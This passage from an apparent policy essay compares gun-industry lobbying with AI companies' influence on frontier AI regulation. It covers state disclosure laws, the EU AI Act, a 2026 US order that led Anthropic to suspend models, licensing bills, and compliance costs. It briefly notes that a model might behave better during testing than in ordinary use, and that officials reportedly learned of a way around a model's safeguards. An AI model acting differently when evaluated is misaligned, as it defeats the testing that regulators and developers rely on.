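Companies can also use all these channels to weaken rules, and Moss and Carpenter think this is probably now more common than using them to tighten rules. Gun trade groups have lobbied in both directions. In 1993 an association of gun shops asked Congress for stricter licensing, whereas the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), which represents the firearms industry as a whole, now opposes new state licensing rules.

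In *Testimony in Opposition to House Bill 3076*, the NSSF's Michael Findlay (2025) objected to a proposed Oregon dealer licence that would cost $50 to $1,500 and require annual inspections and continuous video surveillance. He said it could force many small retailers out of business. The NSSF's Chris Kopacki (2026) made a similar argument against a Maryland bill that would require dealers and employees who handle guns to take training and pass an exam every year. The NSSF's *Delaware Member Alert* (2026) urged dealers to testify against a state licence that would add fees, monthly inventories and police inspections.

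The argument about small shops is weaker for Oregon's proposed fee, which rose with a dealer's sales and so would have burdened small shops less than a flat fee. It is stronger for security cameras and steel window bars, which cost about the same for a shop that sells 50 guns a year as for one that sells 500. The training requirement falls in between, since a large shop has more people to train but can more easily spare one of them for a day.

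The NSSF also has its own reasons to oppose these rules. The shops that wrote to Congress in 1993 competed with home dealers, but gunmakers do not compete with dealers and probably sell more when customers have more places to buy. Small shops also make sympathetic witnesses, regardless of who else would benefit. None of this makes the testimony a case of capture.

### Smith & Wesson and the liability shield

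By 2000 more than two dozen cities and counties were suing gunmakers over the cost of gun violence. That March Smith & Wesson, one of the largest American handgun makers, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration. The company promised to fit locks to its guns, to develop guns that only an authorised user could fire, and to sell only through dealers who followed a code of conduct. In return, the federal government and some of the cities agreed not to pursue lawsuits against it.

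The NRA denounced Smith & Wesson, and many gun owners boycotted it. No other major gunmaker signed the agreement. Tomkins, the company's British owner, had bought it for $112.5 million in 1987 and sold it for $15 million in 2001. The boycott was probably not the only reason for the low price, because the buyer also took on the company's debts and the risk of the remaining lawsuits. Still, other gunmakers could see that signing a similar agreement risked a boycott.

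The industry then obtained protection from lawsuits without having to make any such promises. In 2005, with support from the NRA and the NSSF, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against gunmakers and dealers over crimes committed with their guns. People can still sue over defective guns or sue companies that knowingly broke gun laws. The Supreme Court applied the Act in 2025 when it unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against Smith & Wesson and other American companies.

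Supporters argued that a company selling a legal product should not have to pay for what criminals do with it, and that legal costs alone could bankrupt small gunmakers. The Act weakened the main alternative to licensing, letting courts make careless sellers pay damages. The law is a plausible case of weakening capture, since the industry openly sought it and clearly benefited. Whether the public lost depends on whether the lawsuits would have made companies more careful or only made guns more expensive.

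### What decides which way an industry pushes

A company's profit depends on the size of the market, its share of that market and what it earns on each sale. A safety rule can increase a company's share by driving out rivals, but it can also shrink the market. Suppose a gunmaker has a fifth of a market of one million guns a year and earns $50 on each gun. A new rule forces some rivals out, which raises the gunmaker's share to a quarter, and it still earns $50 on each gun after paying to comply.

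| | Guns sold in the market | Company's share | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000,000 | 20% | $10 million |
| Rule; market shrinks by 10% | 900,000 | 25% | $11.25 million |
| Rule; market shrinks by 30% | 700,000 | 25% | $8.75 million |
| Rule; market shrinks by 10% and a tenth of the company's customers leave in protest | 900,000 | 22.5% | $10.1 million |

The company gains from the rule unless the market shrinks by more than a fifth. A boycott can remove nearly all of that gain. Every gunmaker would then prefer a competitor to ask for the rule and take the blame.

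Import limits in the 1960s suited American gunmakers because foreign rivals bore the cost. Smith & Wesson, by contrast, accepted costs that its rivals did not have to pay, and customers also punished it. State dealer licences are unattractive to gunmakers because they apply to every shop and may reduce total sales.

Drug companies have more reason to accept strict rules, because approval reassures patients and doctors, which can enlarge the market. A company may also support regulation because it fears that a careless rival will cause a disaster and turn the public against the whole industry. Regulation supported for this self-interested reason can still benefit the public.

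### What experts expected of AI companies

For a study of AI policy in the United States, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
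|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as presenting regulation as a threat in a race with China | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, such as withholding details of models | 9 |
| Companies' technical and social status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The counts reflect what the experts noticed and don't measure how much each channel changed policy. They suggest companies had more influence over how officials thought about AI than over their careers or campaign funds. One former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. Several experts mentioned companies withholding information, and one gave the example of OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

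Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition. One of these three thought that AI companies were not yet trying to do this because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason is out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public by mid-2026. Another argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because few newcomers can afford that anyway.

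Other experts could see why a large company might want regulation. The former staffer suggested that such a company could try to turn its existing practices into law, which would cost it little and force competitors to match them, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies supported AI regulation in public but were much less supportive in private.

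AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. This shows that journalists and researchers often described such behaviour, but it cannot show how often the behaviour changed a rule, because the articles covered moments when lobbying was especially intense and a company can follow one of these patterns without success.

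In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf warns that regulation meant to make AI safer is at risk of capture. The policy implications depend on how companies would use their influence. If leading companies would use licences to keep out rivals, that is a reason for fewer or simpler licences, but if they would mainly weaken the rules, having fewer rules would give them much of what they wanted.

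### AI lobbying and campaign money in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Older technology companies still spend more. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft $5 million, Anthropic $3.5 million and OpenAI $2.2 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone.

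These totals are a poor guide to what the companies want from safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and military contracts (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). A company can also use the same lobbying budget to support one AI bill and oppose another.

The disagreement is clearer in campaign spending. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) explains that two networks spent most of the AI money in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

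The side favouring regulation was well funded too. Public First Action, the non-profit group at the centre of the second network, had raised more than $80 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) said that it had given the group $40 million in total after a second payment in July, and that the group could not use the money to influence elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the first payment as support for a group backing candidates who favour AI safety. Both descriptions can be accurate, because money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

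The largest contest was the Democratic primary for a New York House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did little to advance lighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the two networks' combined spending on Bores, $21.3 million, or about 42 percent of their total primary spending.

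Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

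Spending that fails to win elections may still influence legislators. Those who saw $8.1 million spent against the author of an AI law may hesitate to write one, and that effect would not show up in election results. But they also saw Public First spend almost twice as much to defend him, and they may fear the companies' money less than they fear voters who distrust AI companies. Gun buyers punished Smith & Wesson for accepting safety rules, whereas AI companies risk a public backlash if they resist them.

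## Safety laws and proposed licences for frontier AI

The state laws that Leading the Future and Public First fought over mostly require AI developers to publish documents and report accidents. No American statute requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. In June 2026, however, a federal order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers, and OpenAI then delayed the general release of a model at the government's request.

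### Proposals for a licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license companies to build AI systems above a certain level of capability, and revoke the licences of those that broke its safety standards. At the same hearing the psychologist Gary Marcus asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" in which the government would weigh the risks and benefits of each product released on a large scale.

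*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the case in more detail. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not write on behalf of their employers. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that a developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, and that models can spread quickly. They wanted governments to set and enforce safety standards and to require developers to register and report.

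Anderljung and colleagues presented licences as one option for enforcement. A government could instead give an authority the power to find and punish violations. If it chose licences, it could require them for releasing a model, or for training one as well. The researchers suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computation, but admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

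*Certified Safe* describes how a licensing scheme could work. It borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, and would apply to any model above a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. The stages are:

1. Before training, the company applies for authorisation. It describes the model and the timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow, and shows that it has the agreed safety and security measures in place.
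2. During training, the regulator monitors progress. The regulator lists the requirements that the model must meet for release, and the company plans experiments to test each one.
3. After training, the company carries out the experiments. The regulator verifies the results and checks them against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions for release and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

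*Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator step in before a model exists, earlier than the FDA does for its products, because someone could steal a finished model before its release, or the company could use it internally without telling anyone.

If the regulator wrote down the requirements in advance, a company would know what it has to prove. But the regulator would then have to know what makes a model safe enough to release, and *Certified Safe* lists this among the main obstacles to its own scheme. A compute threshold could also cover harmless models. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends that governments and companies first improve their tests, begin to define when a model is ready for release, and find better ways to track who is using large amounts of computation.

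### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. They doubt that the FDA's version would have suited frontier AI in 2024, but they do not think the obstacles are permanent.

One problem with licensing AI models is deciding what the regulator has approved. A drug's active molecule stays the same after approval, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. A developer or a customer can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to other software, and either change can make it more dangerous. If a company updated its model every month and each update needed a ten-week review, two or three updates would always be waiting. If the regulator exempted small updates, a series of them could add up to a large change that nobody had reviewed.

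Frontier AI testing also lacks clear endpoints, the outcomes a trial sets out to measure. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have established ways to measure it. Nobody has a complete list of the harms an AI model might cause, let alone their probabilities. Developers use "red teams", people who try to make a model misbehave, but they tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the stress tests banks ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

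Rare failures are harder to catch in testing. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. If a model fails dangerously once in a billion requests, testers would need about three billion typical requests for the same chance of seeing a failure. A popular service might handle that many within days.

The regulator must also know that development and testing are taking place. A large drug trial is difficult to run in secret because hospitals and doctors take part. A company could train a model without telling anyone, but the largest training runs need data centres whose owners might notice. Even in the drug industry, companies do not always complete the follow-up studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that only 26 of 85 had been completed after five years.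 Close supervision also takes many people. American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work only where a few large firms dominate, because a regulator can keep track of them. If they are right, AI licensing would be easiest to run in a market that already had little competition. They recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation first, and American states have since begun with rules much lighter than licensing.

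### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. A year later he signed a milder bill, S.B. 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

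New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. It requires developers to publish their plans for managing serious risks and to report safety incidents to the state, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Illinois then passed S.B. 315. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, with the same scope, definitions and core duties.

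The full duties in California and New York apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of about $500 million or more in the previous year. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could therefore train a larger model than any rival and avoid the full duties. The laws focus on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

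CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, shows where the three laws differ:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside evaluation of models | Optional; developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional; developer must disclose whether it used one | Compulsory |
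| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

In California, a developer must also publish a report on a new model's abilities, intended uses and catastrophic risks before releasing the model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

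The California and New York laws are disclosure laws. A developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but no official has to approve the framework or the model before release. Illinois also requires an audit, but this is not a licence because the developer does not need the state's permission to release the model.

Earlier versions of the California and New York bills also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from both. CSIS attributes the requirement's fragility to industry opposition. It also finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that became law resembled leading companies' existing practices. This fits the prediction, made by most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, that industry influence would weaken the rules.

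### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Developers of general-purpose models above 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. The European AI Office can impose these heavier duties on a smaller model if it judges the model dangerous enough.

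In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, counted three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to CSIS. The first number is probably too low, because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use and Epoch has to estimate it. But the counts suggest that Europe's lower threshold covers several times as many models.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code agree to outside evaluations, unless their model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They have two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. The code covers some dangers the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

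The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. These powers make the Act much stronger than a disclosure law, but it does not require a licence, since a developer may release a model without the Commission's prior approval.

### The order to Anthropic

The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation, but its position began to shift in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to a model called Mythos. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering a process to ensure that such models were "proven safe" before release.

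The executive order that followed at the start of June was weaker. It set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it made new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described it as the first known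 use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and it said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have known more than it told the company. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

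At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this amounted to government approval, and that OpenAI's cooperation was hardly voluntary because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, likewise said after the June order that the United States already had an informal licensing regime.

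I think the description is fair, because after June developers had good reason to fear that the government would stop a model it had not agreed to. OpenAI already let CAISI test its models, so it might have accepted a delay anyway, but the Anthropic order made refusing much riskier.

### Discretion and a statutory licence

A licensing statute normally sets out who must apply, what evidence they need and how they can challenge a refusal. A drug company knows before trials begin what it will have to prove, whereas Anthropic received a letter with no detailed reasons and could only guess what to fix.

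Members of Congress from both parties complained about this. In a letter dated 18 June, four representatives asked the Commerce Department what legal authority it had and how it had reviewed the models (Office of Representative Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision, according to the text published by Capitol Releases. Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators were still asking in August about standards they considered opaque.

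Suppose a published rule barred any model that outside testers could use to break into more than five of 100 test systems. A developer could run the test itself, improve its safeguards and dispute a result it thought was wrong. Its competitors would face the same limit. If officials can instead stop a model simply because they believe it threatens national security, the developer has no test to prepare for and has more to gain from staying on good terms with them.

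Published criteria also make favouritism easier to detect. Carpenter suggests that an agency's drift away from its statute is a sign of capture, but nobody can look for that drift if the statute gives no standard for the decision. The Center for American Progress notes that the government had already acted against Anthropic in a dispute over a military contract, shortly before OpenAI signed its own military contract. This does not prove that the June order was a punishment, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated the two companies differently because their models posed different risks.

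There are good reasons to leave officials some discretion, since they may have to act within hours and publishing the reason for an order could show attackers how to exploit the model. A written test could also miss a new danger, given Carpenter and Ezell's point about unclear endpoints. A statute can deal with these problems by allowing a short emergency order and then requiring officials to give a court their reasons, in secret if necessary. But a statute without clear criteria, such as one that let an official block any model he considered too dangerous, would leave developers almost as uncertain as they were in June.

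### The commitments signed at the White House

On 29 September President Trump and technology executives signed safety commitments at a White House lunch. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a critical account of the event, Görgen (2026) says the text encourages companies to control their models during training, set up a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other computer systems, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said meant each company's own board.

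The document describes itself as "morally binding". According to Görgen, it gives no public authority the right to receive the audits or punish a company that breaks its commitments. The commitments are therefore neither a licence nor a disclosure law.

The government has since added deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names the six companies involved as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still calls the agreement "nonbinding".

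The administration may also have made it compulsory for AI companies to report and fix security incidents. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a news aggregator's account, says that the administration ordered all AI companies to do so on 9 October, without specifying any penalties. Even if that account is right, companies would report incidents after the harm had occurred, and the reports would not give the government a say over release.

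The largest developers are also planning rules of their own. Görgen says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing a private standards body since July and hope to launch it by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how companies report incidents.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has considered compulsory testing since at least 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Most proposals in the first half of 2026 were milder. Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had asked for licences in 2023, published a plan in June that would write recent state laws into federal law.

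Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill the same week. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety reports and tell CAISI about accidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In return, it would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

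In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would add a new official at the Commerce Department. The official would license the organisations that check developers' work, but not the developers themselves (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend a model, even one that a company uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

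*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were under discussion by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
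- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican and several Democratic backers, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of these powers would take 18 months to come into effect.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

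Only the MONITOR Act is plainly a licensing law, in the form of product approval. The SAFE AI Act comes close, because a developer would have to pass government tests and an official could refuse approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could normally release a model without permission, but the government could stop the release.

These proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. But in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute article that favours light regulation, Londono (2026) points out that a bill would still have to survive a presidential veto. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the administration's current practice official. If the president vetoed it, he could keep that practice without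 having to publish any criteria.

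## Whether AI licensing would protect the leading developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could easily afford to apply for the approval that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require. The requirement would benefit them only if it cost smaller developers proportionately more or delayed those developers longer, and if customers could not switch to models outside the scheme.

### Compliance costs and training costs

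Training a frontier model has become extremely expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives estimated training costs of $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. It also cites a 2024 forecast of about $1 billion for the next generation and $10 billion for the one after. Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

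Published estimates of compliance costs are much lower. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a company would pay up to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system for AI and about €71,000 a year to run it, or roughly $450,000 in the first year. The study covered "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compared the cost of the most "heavy-handed" requirements in a draft of the Act with the total investment in each general-purpose model it examined.

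Many other estimates concern businesses that use AI. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the free-market think tank AEI, describes Californian rules that require such businesses to assess risks and notify customers. The cost of complying with those rules is weak evidence about the effects of licensing developers.

Approval would require tests as well as paperwork, so suppose it costs $5 million per model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the same price per operation, training a model at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $200 million. If computing now costs a quarter as much, that falls to $50 million, and training a model at Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ costs $5 million, the same as approval.

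| Developer | Training run | Paperwork ($450,000) | Approval ($5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $1 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Just above the American threshold | $50 million | 0.9% | 10% |
| Just above the European threshold | $5 million | 9% | 100% |
| Below both thresholds | $1 million | 0 | 0 |

The burden of approval, as a share of training costs, is 20 times as large for a company just above the American threshold as for a leading laboratory. Comparing it with training costs alone overstates the effect on both, because developers also pay for researchers and experiments. If the final training run made up a fifth of the smaller company's budget, approval would add 2 percent to its costs. Investors might dislike the increase, but it would seldom stop them from investing. A company near the European threshold would have much more reason to stay below it.

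Compliance may also get cheaper. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI will take over some of the work. This should help small companies mainly with documents and reports, since they would still have to pay for outside tests.

### The cost of waiting

Delay could cost developers more than the tests. At the 8 and 15 percent returns in the earlier drug example, a three-month wait on a $1 billion model would cost an established developer $19 million and a newcomer $36 million. Both would also lose sales, and if a model sells well for only a year before a better one replaces it, they would lose a quarter of that year.

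Leading developers would gain an advantage if the regulator approved their models faster. Carpenter's work on the FDA suggests it might, because officials would know more about Anthropic's standards than a newcomer's. But leading developers would often be the first to seek approval for new AI abilities, and Stern found that the first medical devices of their kind took longer to approve. Neither study can show which effect would be larger for AI.

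### How a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two and a half years, the $50 million model in the table will cost $25 million in mid-2029 and $12.5 million at the end of 2031. A company with $25 million to spend is well below the American threshold today but would reach it in 2029 on the same budget.

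The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 81 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will exceed 10²⁵. As of May 2026, Epoch AI had counted only three models above 10²⁶, although it probably missed some. The leading laboratories each release several models, so 81 models would come from far fewer than 81 companies. Even if no small company crossed the threshold, the extra licence applications could lengthen the queue for everyone.

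*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that the EU's threshold should rise as frontier models use more training computation. This would spare smaller companies from needing a licence, but a model does not become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one. Developers also keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2029 will probably be more capable than one from 2026. Raising the threshold makes sense if defences against misuse improve at least as fast as model capabilities. If they don't, a regulator could have a sound safety reason not to raise it, even though more small companies would need licences.

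A threshold based on training compute can also miss dangerous models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers how regulation should work if progress depends less on the initial training run. In the EU, using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model creates only a presumption that it poses systemic risk. Developers can contest that presumption, and large companies can better afford the lawyers to do so.

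### Models already on sale

If a licensing law exempted existing models, their owners could keep selling them while competitors waited for approval. The exemption would be worth much less than the 1986 exemption for existing machine guns. One AI model can serve any number of customers, so the exemption creates no scarcity, and a model goes out of date within months. The exemption's value would depend on how long approval took. A ten-week review would give exempt models a brief advantage, but a year-long backlog could protect them for most of their useful lives.

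Congress could instead require existing models to qualify. The leading laboratories already test their models extensively, so they would probably be ready first. If the regulator removed every other model from the market until it qualified, those laboratories could gain as URL Pharma did with colchicine. Setting the same deadline for all developers would avoid most of this advantage.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

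The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. No regulator can recall such a model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch its model off, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

An honest regulator would be more cautious about open-weight models than about closed ones. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm a month. If the developer switched the model off after a month, the expected harm would be $20 million. If people kept using downloaded copies for two years, it would be $480 million. Waiting for more evidence is valuable in Carpenter's model of drug approval, and it would be more valuable for a release that nobody can undo.

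Stricter treatment of open weights would help companies that sell access to closed models, whether or not they asked for it. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, compares the danger to drug companies designing an approval path so costly that no generic could reach the market. It describes Anthropic's proposal as a restriction on open models because the government could block any frontier model that failed independent tests. Closed models would have to pass the same tests, so the comparison would be stronger if passing required something only a closed model could provide, such as a way to switch off every copy.

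Chinese open-weight models make it harder for a licence to protect American companies. Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models, and American businesses can run them on their own computers. If a licensing law did not cover these models, customers could switch to them to avoid any price rise, and the leading American developers would bear the cost of licensing with little protection in return. If the law did cover them, the government would have to police businesses and cloud providers, and the law could shield American developers much as the sporting test shielded gunmakers.

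A licence that excluded Chinese models would also affect American start-ups. In July 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to calls for treating Chinese models as products of intellectual-property theft. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his claim that two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Sacks said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He was not discussing a safety licence, but one that excluded Kimi would force companies like these to find another model.

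Licensing would probably weaken the leading laboratories if it covered only closed American models, but it could protect them considerably if it also kept out open-weight and foreign models.

### Evaluators who depend on access

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model in depth. METR, a non-profit and the best known of these evaluators, said in 2025 that it accepted free model access and computing credits from developers but no payment for its evaluations. Control over access still gives developers influence, because an evaluator may soften a harsh report if it expects to lose access for publishing it.

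Developers can reduce this problem by giving up control over access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier company give evaluators continuing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. But a voluntary commitment lets the company choose its evaluator and later withdraw. A law guaranteeing access would protect the evaluator better.

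Evaluators can also become a barrier to entry. If only a few groups can test a frontier model and they spend most of their time inside the leading laboratories, a newcomer may have to wait for testing. The evaluators will also know the leading companies' systems best, and could become as familiar with those companies as the FDA is with large drug makers.

### Who alleges capture, and who denies it

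Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's theory to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as Baptists and some AI chief executives as bootleggers who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were spreading fear of human extinction.

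Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". In October 2025, Sacks called Anthropic's approach "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

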